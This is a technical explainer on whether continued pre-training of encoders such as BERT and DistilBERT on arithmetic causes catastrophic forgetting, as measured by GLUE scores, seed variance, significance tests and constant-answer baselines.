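# Specialised Reasoning Training and General Language Understanding: The Evidence from GLUE

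## What are GLUE, continued pre-training and catastrophic forgetting?

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a suite of nine English tasks from 2018 that researchers use to score how well a language model handles sentences and pairs of sentences. Continued pre-training is further training of an existing language model on a particular kind of data, such as medical papers, arithmetic problems or computer programs. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data. Someone who trains a model on arithmetic, logic or code to improve its reasoning in that domain may reasonably worry that its general command of English will suffer. One way to check is to compare the model's GLUE scores before and after the extra training.

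### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Many of the experiments on this question used encoder models, which turn text into numerical representations for classification and do not write text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best known of them, a Google model of the same name. Its smaller version has 110 million parameters and its larger one has 340 million. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training, and they store whatever the model has learned about English.

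BERT acquires that knowledge in pre-training, the first and by far the largest training stage, in which a model learns by predicting words in text. BERT was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Its main task was masked language modelling (MLM), in which a program hides some of the words and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden words are the correct answers.

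The program picks 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) for the model to predict. Devlin and colleagues use the example "my dog is hairy", where the program picks "hairy". Eight times in ten it replaces the word with a blank, one time in ten it substitutes a random word, such as "apple", and one time in ten it leaves "hairy" in place. The right answer is "hairy" in every case, and the size of the model's error determines how its parameters change. The last two cases are included because blanks never occur in later use, and because a model that cannot tell which words it will have to predict must keep a usable representation of all of them. BERT went through the whole collection of text about 40 times. Good predictions require some grammar and some knowledge of dogs, which is why this training produces a broadly useful model.

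In the second stage, fine-tuning, a researcher trains the pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task, such as sentences labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For GLUE, Devlin and colleagues added one new layer that converts BERT's summary of the input into a probability for each label, then updated all the parameters over three passes through the labelled data. Each task starts from a fresh copy of the same pre-trained model, so a full set of GLUE results comes from several separate models.

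An encoder's GLUE score therefore measures how good a starting point its pre-trained parameters are for fine-tuning. If researchers add an extra stage of training between pre-training and fine-tuning and keep the fine-tuning the same, any change in the score comes from the extra stage or from chance.

### Continued pre-training

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment of this kind on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT pre-trained on 160 gigabytes of text. They continued the masked-word exercise for a single pass through one of four collections (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews), then fine-tuned the model on classification tasks from the same field. These were not GLUE tasks, but the same reasoning applies to GLUE.

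Training on relevant text improved scores. On a task about why one paper cites another, the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 after training on computer science papers. On a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, it rose from 81.9 to 84.2 after training on biomedical papers.

The control condition matters more here. Gururangan and colleagues also gave each task a model with extra training in an irrelevant field, and that model usually did worse than RoBERTa without the extra training. The chemistry score fell to 79.4 after training on product reviews. A task on partisan news fell from 86.6 to 76.4 after training on computer science papers, though its test set holds only 65 articles and the scores varied by about five points between runs. Both computer science tasks, however, improved a little after training on news. Still, extra training on well-written English can lower a score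 when the text comes from an irrelevant field. Rows of sums are presumably further from the sentences in GLUE than reviews are from chemistry abstracts, so some drop in GLUE scores would not be surprising.

Researchers accept that risk because models learn some kinds of reasoning poorly from ordinary text. In *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models*, Geva, Gupta and Berant (2020) give the example of a passage about two art galleries, one founded in 2007 and the other in 2008, and a question about how many years after the first the second opened. The answer, 1, is not in the passage, so a model cannot copy it. The model has to work out the values of the two numbers from their tokens and subtract. Filling in blanks in encyclopedia articles gives little practice at this.

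Geva and colleagues built GenBERT, a version of BERT that can generate answers. When they fine-tuned it only on DROP, a set of labelled reading questions that require calculation, it scored 49.3 out of 100, roughly 20 points below earlier systems with special-purpose arithmetic modules.

A program can, however, generate as many arithmetic examples as needed. Geva and colleagues added two training steps before fine-tuning. One used bare expressions such as 3 + 4 + 11 = 18. The other used passages generated from templates, such as accounts of how many families commanders recruited in Spain, with questions about the totals. GenBERT's score on DROP then rose to 72.3. This is skill injection, continued pre-training meant to add one narrow ability. To avoid catastrophic forgetting, Geva and colleagues continued ordinary language-model training alongside the arithmetic. They checked for forgetting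 with SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension test, rather than with GLUE.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The idea of catastrophic forgetting is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who were studying neural networks as models of human memory, trained a small network on addition facts involving the number one. When they then trained it on facts involving two, it quickly forgot the first set. Roger Ratcliff reported similar failures in 1990. Psychologists saw this as evidence against the networks as a theory of memory, since children who learn to add two do not suddenly forget how to add one.

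Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses the same parameters for different tasks. *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling* (Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan, 2022) describes a model that learns task A and then trains on task B. Parameters that were vital for A shift to values that suit B, and performance on A often falls. Nothing in the training signal for B rewards the model for staying good at A. Freezing all the parameters would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent learning, so the practical aim is to balance retaining A with learning B.

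In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace catastrophic forgetting from the first studies through image classifiers and reinforcement learning to large language models. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier abilities. Researchers later applied it to language models.

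A model's score can fall for at least three reasons, so a fall does not show that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

The parameters may no longer hold the knowledge. This is erasure, and the only cure is to teach the material again.

Alternatively, the model may still have the knowledge but have stopped expressing it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this spurious forgetting and tested for it in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Practice on one half cannot teach the answers to the other, so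 a model that had lost the facts would score near zero. The model scored close to 100% when retrained from the point where its accuracy was lowest, and 96% when retrained after the new training had ended.

Palit and colleagues found that recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, even though the model was training only on new facts, before a slower and more lasting decline. They conclude that forgetting combines a reversible loss of access with a gradual erosion of individual facts. Both studies rely mainly on invented biographies, so that the experimenters know exactly which facts a model has seen. It is much less clear whether a model's command of grammar behaves like its memory of biographical facts.

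The third possibility is that long or unusual training makes a model hard to train further, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Such a model may retain everything it learned before and still learn a new task slowly or poorly.

These distinctions affect how to interpret GLUE scores because every encoder is fine-tuned before it is scored, much as Zheng and colleagues retrained models to recover hidden knowledge. If extra training had merely hidden a model's knowledge of grammar, fine-tuning on thousands of labelled sentences should recover much of it. A score that stays low after fine-tuning suggests instead that the knowledge was erased or that the model no longer trains well, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

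### The nine tasks

In *GLUE* (2018), Wang, Singh and colleagues at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind objected that most language-understanding systems of the time worked on one task and struggled outside it. They wanted a benchmark that would favour models able to share knowledge across tasks, so they included several tasks with little training data, on which a model trained from scratch does badly. They took all the training data from existing datasets that the field considered interesting and hard.

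The training sizes and metrics below come from Wang and colleagues. They do not report sizes for the development sets, the labelled examples held out from training that most papers use to compare models. The development set sizes come from the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, and match those in the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Metric | Training | Development |
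|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | Matthews correlation | 8.5k | 1,043 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | Accuracy | 67k | 872 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | Accuracy and F1 | 3.7k | 408 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, on a scale up to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 7k | 1,500 |
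| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | Accuracy and F1 | 364k | 40,430 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | Accuracy, on matched and mismatched genres | 393k | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | Accuracy | 105k | 5,463 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | Accuracy | 2.5k | 277 |
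| WNLI | Whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | Accuracy | 634 | 71 |

The released training set for STS-B has 5,749 pairs, not the 7k listed in the original GLUE paper. The 7k figure looks like the training and development sets added together.

CoLA tests grammar most directly. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected its 10,657 sentences from textbooks and articles on linguistics, where experts had already marked them as good or bad. "They can sing" is acceptable, and "many evidence was provided" is not. About 70% of the sentences are acceptable, so a model that gives the same label to everything would be right about 70% of the time. This is the constant-answer score, and it makes plain accuracy a poor measure. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation instead:

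$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here *TP* and *TN* count the acceptable and unacceptable sentences that the model labels correctly, *FP* the unacceptable sentences it accepts, and *FN* the acceptable ones it rejects. A perfect model scores 1. A model whose answers are unrelated to the correct labels scores about 0, however unbalanced the data, and a model that accepts every sentence scores 0 by convention. Five doctoral students in linguistics averaged about 0.70 on a sample, so a score of 0.5 is better than a comparison with a perfect score suggests.

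MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, showed people a sentence and asked them to write one that must be true given the first (entailment), one that might be (neutral), and one that cannot be (contradiction). In one pair from the development set, the first sentence is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the second is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, since there are other reasons to eat dairy, though one of the four people who checked the pair called it an entailment. The "matched" evaluation examples come from the five genres in the training data, and the "mismatched" ones come from five others.

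RTE is the same kind of task, with two labels and far less data. One item pairs the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" with a second sentence that drops the "No" and the "Yet". The correct label is "not entailment", but a model that only measures word overlap will get it wrong because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. For STS-B, Pearson correlation compares the values of the model's similarity ratings with those of human ratings, and Spearman correlation compares their rankings.

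Wang and colleagues calculate the overall score by averaging the metrics within any task that has two, then taking the unweighted average of the nine task scores. RTE therefore counts for as much as MNLI, which has more than 150 times the training data. Devlin and colleagues, however, left WNLI out of their table because no submitted system had beaten the 65.1 scored by always giving the same answer. As a result, the larger BERT model has an average of 82.1 in their paper but an official score of 80.5. Averages from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same tasks.

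### The question

To test whether specialised training weakens general language understanding, researchers can compare a pre-trained model with a copy that has had continued pre-training on arithmetic, logic or code. They measure both models on the specialised skill, then fine-tune both on GLUE in the same way. If the copy is better at the specialised skill, the question is whether it scores lower on GLUE, by how much, and on which tasks.

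Sharma and colleagues measured both arithmetic and language understanding in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Training on addition and subtraction reduced the model's typical error on such problems from about 34 to about 1.6. Its score on CoLA, which tests grammar, fell from 0.48 to zero, but its accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%.

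## How is GLUE used as a check, and what can it miss?

The collapse on CoLA that Sharma and colleagues found after arithmetic training is clearly damage of some kind. The 2.1-point drop on SST-2, the film review task, is harder to judge. Its development set has 872 sentences, so the drop amounts to about 18 extra mistakes. Whether that matters depends on how much scores vary by chance and on what a model with no useful pre-training would score.

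### The usual comparison

A comparison between a pre-trained model and a copy trained on the skill is fair only if both get the same fine-tuning settings, or an equally thorough search for good ones. Researchers fine-tune each model several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and score every run on the task's development set. For each task, they then average each model's scores and subtract one average from the other.

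Researchers use the development sets because the test labels are private, and they can get a test score only by uploading predictions to the GLUE website. *EmbBERT* (2025), which describes an encoder that fits in 2 MB of memory, uses the development set as its test set for this reason.

A thorough GLUE check takes a lot of work. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, introduced a new encoder and tuned it separately for every task. On each of the four small tasks (CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE), they tried every combination of six learning rates, three batch sizes and three training lengths with four seeds, which comes to 216 fine-tuning runs per task for one model. They also chose the best settings on the development set and reported the score on that same set, which slightly inflates the score. This is acceptable in a before-and-after comparison if both models get the same search.

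Running only the new model and copying the original model's scores from an older paper saves half the work, but it can hide damage to the new model. Two earlier papers gave the larger BERT model about 70% on RTE. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the same model 625 times, changing only the seeds, and their best run reached 77.3%. A careful search could similarly raise a damaged model's score enough to match a copied baseline that had no such search.

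Park and colleagues copied most of their baseline scores too, but they checked this by re-running an encoder called Ettin. Its average was within 0.2 points of the published figure. On RTE, the larger Ettin scored 91.7 instead of 92.8, a difference of three sentence pairs. So copying can work for an average when the procedures match, but I would not trust it for a single small task.

Scores also depend on the version of the data. The GLUE organisers reissued QNLI after finding that its first release allowed an easier solution. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, note that the larger BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new version, so comparing a model's score on the new version with a baseline from the old one could hide a loss of that size.

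Another common practice is to start RTE, MRPC and STS-B from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. Park and colleagues do this, and so does *ModernELECTRA* (2026), another recent encoder paper. Dodge and colleagues list an earlier result in which BERT's RTE score rose from 70.0 to 83.4 when it was fine-tuned on a larger task first. The practice is reasonable for ranking encoders but makes forgetting harder to detect, because a damaged model trains on MNLI's 393,000 labelled inference pairs before it is tested on RTE.

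Leaving out WNLI does much less harm, if both averages do so. Many examples in its small development set repeat a training sentence with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training data will get them wrong, as Wang and colleagues explained in the original GLUE paper.

### How large a difference could be chance?

A development set is a sample of the sentences that a task could have contained. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* examples right, the standard error of its accuracy is

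$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that scores 70% on the 277 pairs in RTE, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277), or about 2.8 percentage points. Roughly 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors, so the same model could plausibly score from 65% to 75% on another set of 277 pairs.

The difference between two models' scores is uncertain because both scores are. If the models answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about √2 times that of a single score. In practice it is smaller, because the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. The last column below assumes that exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the examples.

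| Task | Examples | Assumed accuracy | Standard error | Difference chance could explain, separate examples | Difference chance could explain, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | 70% | 2.8 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| MRPC | 408 | 88% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,815 | 85% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A two-point drop therefore means little on RTE or MRPC and a good deal on MNLI.

The standard way to use the shared examples is McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, apply to GLUE. It ignores the examples that both models get right or both get wrong. If only the original model is right on *b* examples and only the retrained model is right on *c*, the test statistic is

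$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good. Suppose that on RTE only the original model is right on 19 pairs, and only the retrained model is right on 9. The retrained model's accuracy is 3.6 points lower, but the statistic is 100/28, or 3.57, just below the threshold. The 18 extra mistakes on SST-2 would exceed the threshold if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 84 of the 872 sentences. A reader needs both models' individual predictions to count the disagreements.

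Card and colleagues also estimated how large a true difference must be for an experiment to detect it 80% of the time. On the GLUE test sets, it must be 1.23 points for RTE, 1.62 for MRPC and 0.67 for matched MNLI. The RTE test set has 3,000 examples, but the development set has only 277, and scaling the RTE estimate to that size raises it to roughly four points.

Most people who use GLUE hope to show an improvement, which is harder with a small sample. But a small sample makes it easy to find "no significant difference", which favours someone who wants to show that arithmetic training did no harm. Reporting the range of true losses compatible with the result is more informative. Under the table's assumptions, an observed drop of two points on RTE is compatible with a true loss of nearly six. Small samples can also make the harm look larger than it is, because the drops that reach significance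 tend to overstate the true loss.

### Seeds and collapsed runs

Even on a fixed set of examples, the same model can score differently each time someone fine-tunes it. The random seed sets the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. To separate these effects, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 sets of starting values with 25 orderings on each of three small tasks, and 15 with 15 on SST-2, for a total of 2,100 runs. The two sources contributed about equally to the variation in scores. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.28 on SST-2. Seed variation of 0.28 points could not easily explain a two-point drop on SST-2, although their model was much larger than DistilBERT.

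Those large figures come partly from failed runs, in which the model gives nearly every example the same label and scores about what a constant answer would. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated why these runs fail. They fine-tuned the larger BERT with 25 seeds, first with the standard three passes through the data and then with 20 passes and smaller steps early in training.

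| Task | Standard recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best | Gentler recipe: mean | Standard deviation | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 | 71.1 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 | 3.9 | 91.2 | 90.3 | 0.8 | 91.7 |
| CoLA (Matthews × 100) | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |

On CoLA the best run hardly changed, while the average rose by more than 16 points.

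Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed because the training signal faded to almost nothing before it reached the lower layers, so the model never learned the task. Its training error stayed near 0.69, the value for a model that gives each of two labels a 50% chance. Many researchers had blamed catastrophic forgetting, and the failed models had become worse at predicting hidden words. But this forgetting was a result of the failed training rather than its cause, and restoring about ten of the 24 layers to their pre-trained values was often enough to bring the ability back.

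When a score collapses after skill training, running more seeds, fine-tuning more gently and checking the training error can help show whether the model lost knowledge or the fine-tuning failed. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such fine-tuning instability in the smaller BERT, so an unlucky seed is a less plausible explanation for the collapse of DistilBERT, which is smaller still. The arithmetic training could still have reduced DistilBERT's plasticity.

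Comparing models requires several seeds even when no run collapses. With a standard deviation of 2.7 points on RTE, single runs of two equally good models can differ by up to 7.5 points at the usual 95% level. This falls to about 3.3 points with five seeds per model and 1.5 with 25. Even when scores are averaged over eight tasks, the variation on RTE, MRPC and CoLA alone can produce a difference of about 1.2 points between two single runs. *ModernELECTRA* reports single-seed results throughout.

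Reporting only the best seed inflates a model's score. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports the best of five runs on five GLUE tasks. The best of five is typically 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about three points on RTE. This does little harm if both models get five runs, but it would hide a three-point loss if the baseline had only one.

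### What would a useless model score?

A score of 70% means something different on each task. The table below gives three reference points. The constant-answer scores use the development-set label counts in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), except for WNLI, where the figure is for the test set. The other columns show test scores. The "no pre-training" scores are from a network that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch on each task, apart from ready-made representations of single words. The scores for the larger BERT and for people come from Nangia and Bowman.

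| Task and metric | Constant answer | No pre-training | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, Matthews × 100 | 0 | 15.7 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 50.9 | 85.9 | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC, accuracy | 68.4 | 69.3 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| STS-B, Pearson × 100 | undefined | 66.0 | 87.6 | 92.7 |
| QQP, accuracy | 63.2 | 81.7 | 89.3 | 80.4 |
| MNLI matched, accuracy | 35.5 | 70.3 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| QNLI, accuracy | 50.5 | 75.7 | 92.7 | 91.2 |
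| RTE, accuracy | 52.7 | 52.8 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI, accuracy | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 95.9 |

F1 can be especially misleading. A model that calls every MRPC pair a paraphrase gets an F1 of 81.2, because it finds all the real paraphrases and is right 68.4% of the time. Dodge and Mosbach give 0.75 as the constant-answer score for MRPC, which matches the average of accuracy and F1. Comparing an F1 of 80 with that 0.75 would make a collapsed model look like a working one.

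The "no pre-training" column shows how well a model can score by learning only from the labelled examples. On SST-2, the network without pre-training scores 85.9%, probably because words such as "dreadful" and "delightful" show the sentiment of most reviews. A model could therefore lose nearly everything it learned in pre-training and still score in the mid-80s. DistilBERT's drop from 89.7% to 87.6% is more than half the distance to 85.9%, though the two models differ and the scores come from different sets of sentences. Scores can fall much further on CoLA, where BERT is about 45 points above the network without pre-training, so CoLA is the task most likely to reveal damage.

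CoLA scores can also change for reasons other than a general loss of grammar. Park and colleagues took an encoder trained to predict hidden words and trained it further to spot words that another model had replaced. Its CoLA score rose from 61.6 to 71.5, while its average on the other tasks rose only from 91.2 to 91.7. Spotting a word that does not belong is very close to judging whether a sentence is acceptable. If one kind of further training can add about ten points on CoLA with little effect on the other tasks, another kind could presumably lower the score.

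### What fine-tuning can conceal

Fine-tuning can restore language ability that the skill training hid. GLUE therefore measures how much ability a model can recover through fine-tuning, not how well it handles language immediately after the skill training.

Nangia and Bowman tested how much BERT's scores depend on fine-tuning data by giving it fewer examples. BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI with the full training set, 76.4% with 5,000 examples, 66.5% with 1,000 and 61.8% with 500. Its CoLA score fell from 60.5 with the full training set to 37.2 with 500 examples. A stricter test of forgetting would compare the original and retrained models after fine-tuning both on a few hundred examples, so that their scores depend more on what they learned before fine-tuning. However, the scores would be noisier and more runs would fail.

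GLUE can also miss the effects of changes in pre-training. Park and colleagues trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. The models kept getting better at predicting hidden words, but their GLUE scores stopped rising after one or two trillion. Changing the proportions of web text, code and other data during training also barely affected scores after fine-tuning. Park and colleagues suspect that the mixture affects which words a model tends to predict, and so how well it does without fine-tuning, but has little effect on its linguistic knowledge. If they are right, a steady GLUE score suggests that this knowledge has held up, but is little evidence of how the model behaves when people use it without fine-tuning.

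### Saturation and surface cues

GLUE became too easy for its original purpose within about a year. To estimate human performance, Nangia and Bowman gave non-experts brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five people on up to 500 test items. The average score was 87.1. By early July 2019 the best model had reached 88.4. However, the human score is a low standard. BERT beat people easily on QQP, but Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions that matched the official labels, while BERT could learn those labels from 364,000 examples.

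Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. They kept RTE and a repaired version of the pronoun task that WNLI was based on, and added questions about whole paragraphs. BERT averaged 69.0, compared with an estimated 89.8 for people. SuperGLUE is not necessarily a better check for forgetting, because several of its development sets are very small. One has 57 examples and another has 100, so a single answer can change a score by a point or more. Models have since matched the human scores on SuperGLUE too, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that SuperGLUE's human baselines are too unreliable to show that models are better than people.

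Saturation is less of a problem for detecting damage than for ranking the best models, because a high score can still drop a long way. A bigger problem is that a model can get some answers right for the wrong reasons. The people who wrote the sentence pairs for MNLI left patterns that give away some of the labels. For example, someone asked to contradict a sentence often just adds "not", so a classifier can guess the label better than chance from the second sentence alone. Models can also use word overlap as a cue. Wang and colleagues found that some of their models treated the deletion of words as a sign of entailment.

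In 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to expose this habit. Its pairs resemble "The lawyer near the doctor slept" and "The doctor slept", where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the conclusion does not follow. BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI usually accepted such conclusions. Wang, Xu and colleagues likewise found in *Adversarial GLUE* that carefully altered sentences could mislead models that had scored above the human baseline. A model might therefore become somewhat worse at understanding sentence structure but keep its MNLI score by still relying on cues such as word overlap.

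GLUE's diagnostic set is a partial remedy that deserves more use. It has 1,100 hand-made examples, labelled by the phenomenon they test, such as double negation, conditionals or relative clauses. To check for cues in the second sentence, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that sentence alone, and the classifiers did no better than chance. Researchers can run their MNLI model on the set without extra fine-tuning. The set would be particularly useful after training on logic, which overlaps with GLUE's inference tasks and could raise those scores while other abilities decline.

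### What GLUE leaves out, and why researchers still use it

No GLUE task requires a model to write anything, recall a fact without a text to consult, or read more than a few sentences. Park and colleagues cut off every GLUE input at 128 tokens. In their results, two encoders scored similarly on GLUE, NeoBERT with 89.0 and a 230-million-parameter LFM2.5 model with 88.2. But on a test of finding the right long document, NeoBERT scored 21.7 and the LFM2.5 model 43.7.

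Encoders are still widely used to search documents, filter training data and score the output of other models, and papers about them still report GLUE scores. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) uses GLUE to test a new way of summarising a sentence for classification, and Park and colleagues report a score of 91.0 for the larger UltraBERT. A researcher can therefore compare a retrained encoder with eight years of results. Fine-tuning also offsets some of its drawbacks by teaching every model the answer format before the test, so a low score is unlikely to come merely from misunderstanding the task.

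GLUE's individual task scores can also show where a loss occurs. *ModernELECTRA* compares an English encoder with a related encoder that spent more than half of its pre-training on other languages. The second encoder's GLUE average was only 0.9 points lower, but its CoLA score was 6.6 points lower. Averaged over eight tasks, the CoLA drop accounts for about 0.8 of the 0.9 points.

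## What happens to a model trained on bare arithmetic?

In three papers published between 2020 and 2023, researchers trained small encoders on arithmetic and then tested their English. GenBERT lost three points on a reading test after training on number problems alone, but almost nothing when its training also included Wikipedia text. After training on arithmetic alone, DistilBERT and BERT fell on several GLUE tasks to the score of a model that doesn't use the sentences at all. The papers on DistilBERT and BERT describe this as catastrophic forgetting. A comparison with much simpler models suggests that on some tasks, most clearly MNLI, the low scores came from failed fine-tuning rather than forgetting.

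### GenBERT and its safeguard

Geva and colleagues trained GenBERT on two computer-generated datasets. The first has one million number problems built from six templates. One template adds and subtracts up to four numbers, as in 517.4 − 17484 − 10071.75 + 1013.21. Others involve finding the average of a list, the earliest of several dates, or the number of days between two dates. In one template, each number is paired with a random dictionary word, and the answer is the word with the smallest or largest number. The number problems therefore contain a little English, but no sentences.

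The second set has 2.5 million examples built on short invented passages. A program generates each passage by filling three to six sentence templates with words from a vocabulary of fewer than 100, about either history or American football. It tracks how many of each thing each character has. If a commander recruits 1,949 Polish families in Spain and a householder recruits 1,996 Japanese families there, the program can generate a question about how many more Japanese families there were and compute the answer, 47.

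GenBERT reads numbers digit by digit, because it never learned to solve the number problems when numbers were split into BERT's usual word fragments. Geva and colleagues also placed each problem at a random position in the model's 512-token input, so that it would learn to calculate anywhere in a text, not only at the start.

For the hidden-word training that protected GenBERT's English, Geva and colleagues used about 700,000 stretches of Wikipedia text. They chose articles on subjects such as wars, economies and sports seasons, along with paragraphs from other articles that contained at least 15 numbers. The training then minimised a weighted sum of the model's errors:

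$$L = L_{\text{numbers}} + L_{\text{passages}} + \lambda L_{\text{MLM}}$$

Here λ sets the weight of the Wikipedia exercise. If a parameter change improves arithmetic but makes the model worse at predicting English words, it raises the last term, so training is less likely to make that change.

Geva and colleagues trained several versions to see what each part contributed, then fine-tuned each version on DROP, which requires calculation, and on SQuAD, which mostly does not. The SQuAD column shows the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

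| Training before fine-tuning | DROP (F1) | SQuAD (exact match) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond BERT's own | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Number problems only | 67.2 | 78.1 |
| Number problems and Wikipedia | 68.2 | 80.7 |
| Passages and Wikipedia | 67.8 | 80.7 |
| Number problems, passages and Wikipedia | 72.3 | 81.3 |

Training on number problems alone lowered the SQuAD score by three points, and adding Wikipedia text recovered 2.6 of them. Adding Wikipedia did not slow the learning of arithmetic, since the DROP score rose by a point. SQuAD's development set has more than 10,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain a three-point gap, but the remaining 0.4 points could easily be chance. The comparison is weakened because Geva and colleagues list only one seed, and the version without Wikipedia also had a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

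Even without protection, GenBERT remained competent at reading comprehension. On its own, this experiment suggests that arithmetic training does mild damage, which adding a little ordinary text to the training can prevent.

### The collapse of DistilBERT and BERT

The DistilBERT experiment produced very different results. Sharma and colleagues trained the model on 21,838 additions and subtractions, without any English text. The numbers were about as large as those in two existing datasets. The model went through the problems 50 times, predicting the hidden result of each one. The researchers then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks and averaged the results over two seeds.

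A year later, *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan, 2023) repeated the experiment with the smaller BERT and all nine tasks. BERT went 60 times through 41,250 plain sums, a random quarter of those in GenBERT's number problems. The skill it gained was narrow. It solved 96.6% of new sums in the same number range but only 7.2% of sums with somewhat larger numbers.

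The table gives both models' scores before and after the arithmetic training, along with the scores a constant answer would get on the same development sets. Correlations are multiplied by 100.

| Task | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after | BERT before | BERT after | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 48.3 | 0.0 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 87.6 | 91.62 | 88.07 | 50.9 |
| MRPC, accuracy | – | – | 86.76 | 70.34 | 68.4 |
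| MRPC, mean of accuracy and F1 | 88.0 | 75.2 | – | – | 74.8 |
| STS-B | 87.4 | 40.0 | 89 | 80 | undefined |
| QQP, accuracy | – | – | 90.61 | 70.49 | 63.2 |
| MNLI, matched | 80.7 | 35.5 | 83.85 | 32.73 | 35.4 |
| MNLI, mismatched | – | – | 84.05 | 32.95 | 35.2 |
| QNLI | – | – | 90.55 | 50.53 | 50.5 |
| RTE | – | – | 65.34 | 47.29 | 52.7 |
| WNLI | – | – | 56.33 | 56.33 | 56.3 |

The MNLI constants come from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018).

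Both papers emphasise how uneven the losses look, but the constant-answer column undermines the contrast each one draws. In the 2022 paper, Sharma and colleagues contrast DistilBERT's collapse on CoLA with its performance on MRPC, where they say it kept much of its ability to recognise sentences with the same meaning. In the 2023 paper, Sharma and colleagues contrast the severe loss on CoLA with the result on WNLI, which seemed not to suffer at all. They conclude that forgetting depends on the task, and use Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on each parameter, to explain why.

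### Scores that require no reading

RTE is the clearest case. Its development set has 146 pairs labelled "entailment" and 131 labelled "not entailment". After arithmetic training, BERT scored 47.29%, exactly what a model would score by answering "not entailment" to all 277 pairs. The match could be a coincidence, since a model guessing at random would get 131 or 146 pairs right, the same as giving one label throughout, about one time in 16. But random guessing would not show any understanding either.

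A model that always gives the same label can score below the most common label's share if it picks a less common one. This can happen when the training examples are split evenly between the labels, as Wang and colleagues report for most GLUE tasks, because a model that learns only the label frequencies then has little reason to favour one label over another.

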